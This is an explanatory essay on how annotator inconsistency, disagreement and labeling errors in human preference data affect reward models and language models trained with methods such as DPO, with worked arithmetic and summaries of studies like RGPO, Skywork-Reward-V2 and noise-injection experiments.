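A change of mind is weak evidence that someone has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses answer 1 in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth learning from. If her choices are independent, she will contradict herself 37.5% of the time when asked the same question again, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, one contradiction raises the probability of no preference to only 57%.

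When an annotator is inconsistent, PluriHarms gives some reason to examine the question as well as the person. Differences between topics accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in its inconsistency measure as differences between annotators. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of that variation. Given the problems with the measure, these results don't prove that hard questions cause inconsistency, but they don't support using background to screen out inconsistent annotators either.

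A simple improvement would be to let annotators say that they are unsure or can't judge, so that someone with no view doesn't have to invent one. If many people chose that option for the same comparison, the developer would have reason to check whether the question was unclear.

### What a split vote can teach a model

Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreement is often informative. They examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset, and concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors contributed to 24% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2, more than in MultiPref.

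Many of these are differences in taste and have little to do with moral values. A developer can choose a house style for length and headings without wronging anyone. Disagreements about refusals raise more serious questions. In the MultiPref sample, 5% of disagreements were about whether to answer or refuse, as in the video game example, and 20% were between two ways of refusing, such as a blunt refusal and one that lectures the user. These percentages are approximate because three of the researchers classified the causes by hand, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.6.

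A standard reward model can lose this information. If three of five annotators choose the refusal and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the training record is the same as if all five had chosen it. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every annotator's choice, but those models still failed to identify divisive comparisons.

One test was whether a reward model gave two answers closer scores when people disagreed about which was better. The model was trained on MultiPref's majority choices. Given one pair of answers that divided people and one that didn't, picking the pair with the smaller score gap identified the divisive one 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

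The researchers then built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. An answer that everyone finds acceptable can have the same average score as one that some people love and others hate, but a narrower range. The model identified the divisive comparison 62% of the time and was just as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. That is an improvement, but the model would still miss many divisive comparisons.

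Later studies suggest that background explains only a small part of these differences. In PluriHarms, people who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings. But annotators' demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included interactions between traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%.

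Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 returned to compare several models. A model tuned to each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one tuned to everyone's. People may share more preferences than their disagreements suggest, or their earlier ratings may have been too few or too noisy to show how their preferences differed. The shared model could also have learned some individual tastes indirectly, because people with different tastes ask different questions.

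### What screening by agreement selects for

If some disagreement reflects values, choosing annotators who agree with the researchers will favour people who share the researchers' values. Suppose half of the candidates share those values, and all candidates are equally careful. The test has 40 comparisons. On 30 of them, values don't matter, and everyone matches the researchers 90% of the time. On the other 10, like-minded candidates match the researchers 80% of the time and the rest match them 20% of the time.

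With a pass mark of 75%, about 99% of the like-minded candidates will pass, compared with about 41% of those who see things differently. The developer's team will then be about 70% like-minded.

OpenAI used a similar cutoff for its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey about their backgrounds, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers acknowledged that their contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model.

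The survey doesn't show whether screening made the team less diverse, because there is no matching survey of the people who failed. The hiring platforms may just have attracted young candidates. A wider mix of nationalities wouldn't guarantee a variety of views either, since everyone had passed the same test.

The unscreened annotators liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened ones did, but this doesn't settle the question either, since people with quite different values could easily agree that it was better than GPT-3.

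A developer can reply that it needs annotators to apply its rules whether or not they agree with them. A referee can enforce the offside rule while believing it should change, and an annotator can apply a policy on weapons that she finds too strict. Coyne offers some support for this view, arguing that companies have a legitimate interest in how their models talk to users, and that treating annotators as an extension of the company makes clear who is responsible for the results. For the same reason, he warns developers against presenting such judgements as the independent verdict of experts or the public.

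This reply works best when the rules settle the question. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An annotator may want the answer to be accurate, to send the user to a doctor and to avoid causing alarm, and the best answer depends on which of these aims she puts first. Unless the developer has ranked the aims, she can follow every rule and still disagree with the developer's staff. A fair test of rule-following would therefore not count such comparisons towards passing.

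### Telling the cases apart

A developer can learn more about an unusual choice by repeating the comparison, asking for a reason and checking whether similar people make the same choice.

| What the developer finds | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator changes her choice and gives a vague reason | A guess, a close call or no preference | Allow "unsure" and give the choice less weight |
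| She repeats it, but her reason contains a factual mistake | An error | Correct her and check similar choices |
| She repeats it, but her reason misstates the instructions | A misunderstanding | Clarify the instructions |
| She repeats it and explains a priority that the rules leave open | A difference in taste or values | Keep the choice and decide whose view should count |

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. That is enough to detect someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators. If someone makes the same choice on 75% of repeated items, 20 repeats give a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Repeats may be more useful for finding difficult comparisons, because the developer can combine results from everyone who saw the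 same comparison.

Written reasons can reveal mistakes that repeats would miss. Chloe's reason for her choice on the altered oven question would show that she had misremembered the conversion formula. If Ines wrote that the game is obviously fiction while the others wrote that the request was illegal, the developer would know that its policy needed a rule about fiction. Reasons aren't always reliable, since people can invent them afterwards or, like Ben, could write "more thorough" every time. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10–20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria, which makes it harder for them to rely on stock phrases.

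A developer can look for patterns within groups by comparing annotators from different groups who agree on most items. If those from one country consistently differ on a particular question, they may hold different values or understand a word differently, and interviews can help distinguish the two. With many groups and questions, some patterns will appear by chance, so the developer should check them on new annotators. An annotator who disagrees alone isn't necessarily wrong, since people with the same background often disagree about values too.

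## Does choosing better annotators produce better language models?

After deciding which disagreements count as errors, a developer still has to decide how much to spend on reducing them. Better annotators cost more to find, train and keep, and the same money could buy more preference judgments from ordinary annotators. The better choice depends largely on whether annotators' mistakes are random or shared.

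### What one choice is worth

Suppose a developer wants its reward model to learn whether people like answers that include a formula. Careful annotators choose the answer with the formula 54% of the time, because the answers differ in many other ways too. An annotator with accuracy a makes the careful choice with probability a and the opposite choice the rest of the time, whatever the comparison. She picks the formula with probability

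50% + 4% × (2a − 1)

which is 52.8% if a is 0.85 and 51.2% if a is 0.65. Her mistakes shrink the margin over 50%, but luck affects the results as much as before. Halving the margin means the developer needs four times as many choices to detect it, so the information in each choice is roughly proportional to (2a − 1)². For the margin to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 1,280 choices at 85% accuracy or 6,940 at 65%. One choice from the better annotator is worth about five from the weaker one.

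The difference is larger when settling a single comparison that has a right answer. Matching one person who is 85% accurate would then take a majority vote of 11 people who are each 65% accurate. But a reward model learns patterns from many comparisons, so the five-to-one figure is usually more relevant.

When annotators of different accuracy judge the same comparison and make mistakes independently, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 1.73 at 85% accuracy, 0.62 at 65%, and zero for someone guessing at random. One annotator at 85% therefore outvotes two at 65%, but not three.

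Less accurate annotators' choices still carry some information. If a developer has 10,000 choices that are 85% accurate and 10,000 that are 65% accurate, the first set is worth about 4,900 perfect choices and the second about 900, so discarding the second loses 16% of the total. But the developer gets the full benefit only by giving the less accurate choices less weight. If it weights all 20,000 equally, they are worth about 5,000 perfect choices, only slightly more than the better set alone. If the weaker annotators were only 60% accurate, the equally weighted mixture would be worth about 4,050, and the developer would do better to leave their choices out.

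When a developer is deciding whom to hire, better annotators are worth the extra money if they cost less than about five times as much per choice as weaker ones. The decision is different once it has paid for the choices, because discarding the weak ones doesn't recover the money.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to mistakes that many annotators share. Suppose careful people prefer the shorter of two kinds of answer 55% of the time, but a fifth of annotators work like Ben and always pick the longer one. The longer answer then wins 56% of the comparisons. With 100 choices the developer might be unsure which kind is better, but with 100,000 it would be almost certain, wrongly, that the longer kind is.

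### When OpenAI discarded weaker choices

The most direct evidence on excluding weaker annotators comes from OpenAI's summarization project, where doing so did not help. Stiennon and colleagues report that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Removing low-confidence choices made the model worse, and removing the annotators who agreed less often with the researchers did not improve it.

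This may be partly because the researchers had already dismissed their weakest annotators, so the ones they left out were probably still well above chance. They also sent most comparisons to only one annotator each, so dropping an annotator removed summaries nobody else had judged. And some annotators would have had low agreement rates only because they were unlucky or had harder comparisons.

The same reasoning supports their decision to collect one choice per comparison. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three did so 77% of the time. If the researchers' choices were right, collecting one judgment on each of three comparisons would provide about twice as much information as collecting three judgments on the same comparison.

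This result is hard to generalise from. The paper gives no figures for the filtering experiments, so readers can't tell how many choices the researchers removed or how much accuracy changed. The task was also narrow, since about two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships. A company that hires thousands of people through suppliers may have much worse annotators than the ones OpenAI kept.

The researchers may also have missed a benefit because of how they measured success. They used annotators' own choices to select their reward models, and presumably to measure accuracy too. If some annotators shared a bad habit, removing them would make the reward model worse at predicting choices that reflected that habit, even if it had become better at identifying good responses.

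### Adding mistakes on purpose

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tested how much labelling errors matter by deliberately adding them to preference data for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. The researchers first trained a large reward model on people's choices and treated its preferences as correct. A smaller language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the large model's preferences, reversed some of the labels, and trained the small model on the result with DPO.

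The measure of success was the win rate, or how often the trained model's answer beat the original model's according to the same reward model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

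The late collapse makes sense if the experiment began with more information than it needed. The summarization data had 93,000 training prompts, which would give about 370,000 pairs. With 30% of the labels wrong, those pairs carry about as much information as 60,000 correctly labeled pairs, and with 45% wrong, they still carry about as much as 3,700. A developer with only 10,000 comparisons would have much less information to spare.

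Gao and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful comparisons. This didn't help when they had flipped labels completely at random, because the remaining comparisons contained just as many errors. It helped when the errors fell mostly on close calls, even though it removed more than half of the data. Very strict filtering left too little data and hurt in every case.

OpenAI's experience with low-confidence choices suggests the opposite. But Gao and colleagues could identify close calls with the same reward model that defined the correct answers, which no developer can do. OpenAI had to rely on how confident its annotators felt.

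Their models are also small and old, and artificial errors differ from human ones. The researchers spread errors evenly or concentrated them on close calls, but people can also make systematic errors, such as favoring longer responses. The experiment shows how well training works despite unsystematic errors, which are easier to handle.

In newer experiments, moderate random labeling error generally does limited damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 0.757 when half were. With only random labels, it scored 0.532, close to guessing. Its scores fell least on safety questions, probably because the better answer was clearer.

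Label errors can, however, damage a reward model in ways its accuracy doesn't show. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's data after researchers had randomly swapped some of the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the two answers' scores in one model, and swapping about 33% halved it in a larger model. Accuracy did not fall at the same rate. The random swaps also had a systematic effect, making scores depend more on length. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, although the two figures may use different kinds of correlation.

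*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies labeling errors that depend on the comparison being judged, which is closer to how people make mistakes. Ordinary DPO's performance fell rapidly as these errors became more common. The performance of a version that estimated how likely each label was to be wrong declined less.

### Correcting choices that people have already made

Another way to test the value of accuracy is to correct an existing dataset and retrain on it. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge each comparison in Anthropic's preference data four times. This produced a clear verdict on most of the 76,256 training comparisons.

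| GPT-4's verdict | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the annotator | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| Opposite choice | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| Evenly split over four attempts | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| Removed as toxic, repeated or empty | 1,236 | 1.6% |

GPT-4 was told to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but Anthropic's annotators had judged the two in separate conversations. Some of the opposite verdicts may come from the different instructions, so the 27.5% isn't an error rate for people.

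Models trained with DPO on the cleaned data scored higher than models trained on the original data. The scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model that had agreed reasonably well with people in an earlier check. On a mixed set of prompts, the average score rose by 0.3 for one of the two models tested and 0.7 for the other. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these gains correspond to winning about 57% and 67% of comparisons against the models trained on the original data. But Starling comes from a project that trained models with AI feedback, so it may favor the same kinds of responses as GPT-4. The gains could mean that the new labels were better, or only that they matched Starling's scoring more closely.

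The same researchers also trained a language model separately with each of four reward models and had people compare its answers with the preferred answers in Anthropic's data. It won 51% of the time when trained with the least accurate reward model, which had scored 46% on the cleaned test set, and 80% when trained with the most accurate, which had scored 78%. The other two reward models scored 70% and 72%, but the language models trained with them won 58% and 80% of the time. More accurate reward models generally produced better language models, but small differences in accuracy were a poor guide to how well the language models performed.

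*RLTHF* (2025) allows a comparison between two sources of human data. It used a model to find choices that looked wrong and reversed them before training with DPO.

| Dataset | Choices reversed | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations | 25% | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| OpenAI's summaries | 20% | 59.4% | 60.2% |

The win rates are measured against the same model without preference training. Correction helped much more with Anthropic's data, which came from annotators it had vetted lightly, than with data from annotators OpenAI had trained and monitored. This is consistent with careful management leaving fewer mistakes to correct. But conversations and summaries are different tasks, and the 0.8-point gain on summaries is small enough to be due to chance.

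*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the strongest evidence for careful annotation. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Adding curated comparisons did, and the model kept improving as the researchers added more. Reversing the labels on discarded comparisons and putting them back improved it further, which means many of them were useful but mislabeled.

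A reward model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the early collection, outscored the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times its size. This result shows that data quality can matter more than quantity, but not that choosing different annotators produces better data. In the project's test of annotation methods, the same annotators made much more useful choices once they had search tools and a stricter procedure.

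### Giving reliable annotators more weight

A developer can also keep every annotator's choices but give more weight to those of reliable annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues call this three-step approach Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026).

1. **Estimate reliability.** The method applies Dawid and Skene's calculation to three possible verdicts: answer 1 is better, answer 2 is better, or they tie. It estimates how often each annotator gives each verdict when each of the three is true. Her reliability score, q, is the average of the three rates at which she is right.
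2. **Remove ties.** It works out the most probable verdict for each comparison and drops the comparison if that verdict is a tie.
3. **Weight what remains.** It adds up the reliability scores on each side, leaving out votes for a tie, and measures how one-sided the result is. Training then puts more weight on one-sided comparisons.

For the last step, let P be the share of the total reliability that supports one answer. The method calculates

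s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the two sides are equal. The training weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1). With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split gets 0.59 and a 2–2 split gets 0.50. Even the most divided comparison that survives the second step therefore has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

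MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, who were real people. Their average q was 0.646, compared with an expected 0.33 for someone choosing at random. The researchers found that the lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons, so a developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would mostly lose people it had little data on.

The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record who made each choice. Huang and colleagues treated the first judgement listed for each comparison as one annotator's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. Any of these six "annotators" could be many people, so their scores are not evidence about individuals.

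The researchers trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two variants, SimPO and IPO. In the ordinary versions, they gave every annotator an equal vote and left out ties. The table shows win rates against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test that corrects for response length.

| Data and training method | Llama, equal votes | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, equal votes | Qwen, RGPO |
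|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | – | 49.1% | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

RGPO did better in all 12 cases, typically by 2 or 3 points. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, it did better in 10 of 12.

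Some of the largest gains reverse losses caused by training with equally weighted votes. Five of the six models trained this way on HelpSteer2 did worse than the same model without any preference training. RGPO raised the Llama models above that starting point but left all three Qwen models below it.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing who is reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so it trained on about a fifth fewer comparisons. When the researchers kept the first two steps but dropped the weighting, Llama's DPO score was 37.5%, most of the way from 35.6% to 38.3%. Better labels could explain this, but so could removing more of the comparisons that divided annotators. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by dropping the same number of divided comparisons without estimating anyone's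 reliability.

A simpler filter, which removed judgements that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses, raised the DPO score on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 45.2%. That is about half the improvement from RGPO, which reached 46.6%. The filter removed only 4% of judgements, so it was a much milder intervention than RGPO.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. The training settings list only one random seed, so the significance tests don't account for random variation between training runs. Changing a setting that controls how steeply the weights rise moved the Arena-Hard score between 44.3% and 46.6% without a clear pattern. Every value beat equal voting, but the main results use the one that scored highest on that test.

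RGPO also assumes that each comparison has one true preference. The researchers describe this as a statistical convenience, not a claim that only one answer can be right, but it still favours consensus. An annotator such as Ines, who disagrees with everyone else, would be rated less reliable even for a carefully considered view.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose similar uses for their consistency checks. A developer could exclude inconsistent annotators or give them less weight, and could treat comparisons on which many people are inconsistent the same way. If the inconsistency is random, giving an annotator less weight is mathematically better than excluding her, unless her choices are close to coin tosses.

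A developer can't easily test how a single annotator affects the finished model. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that companies pool everyone's choices, often with AI-generated data, so nobody can trace the model's performance back to one person. If a company has 100 annotators with an average accuracy of 75% and replaces one at 65% with one at 85%, the information in its data rises by less than 2%. A win rate near 50% on a test of 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, which would hide the effect.

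### How much human comparisons still matter

Developers now have other ways to decide which answers to reward. When a question has a known correct answer, as in many mathematics problems, they can check the model's answer against it, and they can run code to see whether it passes tests. Language models can also choose between answers or grade them against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do.

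These methods reduce the need for human annotators, but they don't cover everything people judged. A program can check that 350 °F is about 177 °C, but not whether someone in the middle of baking would rather have the number alone or the formula as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* makes the same point about complex preferences in general, and in July 2026 Huang and colleagues still treated human judgement as the main source of guidance for open-ended tasks.

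404 Media's 2026 investigation of OpenAI's contractors showed that companies still pay for this work, but developers don't publish how much of the training signal it supplies.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used a small number of human choices to guide a much larger number of automated ones. People checked a set of comparisons, and language models labelled others using similar human-checked comparisons as examples. A reward model trained only on the human-checked comparisons then helped filter the remaining millions. The final set had 26 million comparisons.

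The researchers tested how much humans contributed in the first round of this process. Letting language models curate the data alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. When the language models were shown similar human-checked examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than when they worked alone. Those language models are now out of date, and newer ones may need less help.

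When AI judges learn from human examples, one person's mistake can spread. The Skywork system looks for human-checked comparisons where its reward model disagrees with the label, then retrieves up to eight similar ones for language models to label. If the human label is wrong, the system still retrieves more comparisons like it and may show the language models the wrong label as an example. An annotator's care with each choice may therefore matter more than it did when a reward model averaged over everyone's work, though nobody in the project measured this.

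Developers also test AI judges against people's choices, and errors in those choices make the judges harder to tell apart. Suppose one judge is right on 90% of comparisons and another on 80%, and all mistakes are independent. The judges will score 78% and 71% against people who are 85% accurate, but 62% and 59% against people who are 65% accurate. The 10-point gap shrinks to 7 points with the stronger annotators and 3 with the weaker ones, again in proportion to 2a − 1, so a developer with the weaker annotators needs about five times as many comparisons to tell which judge is better.

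If the annotators all favour longer answers, collecting more comparisons from them won't correct the bias. A judge with the same preference could match their labels better than a more accurate judge does, and the developer might then use the biased judge to label millions of comparisons.
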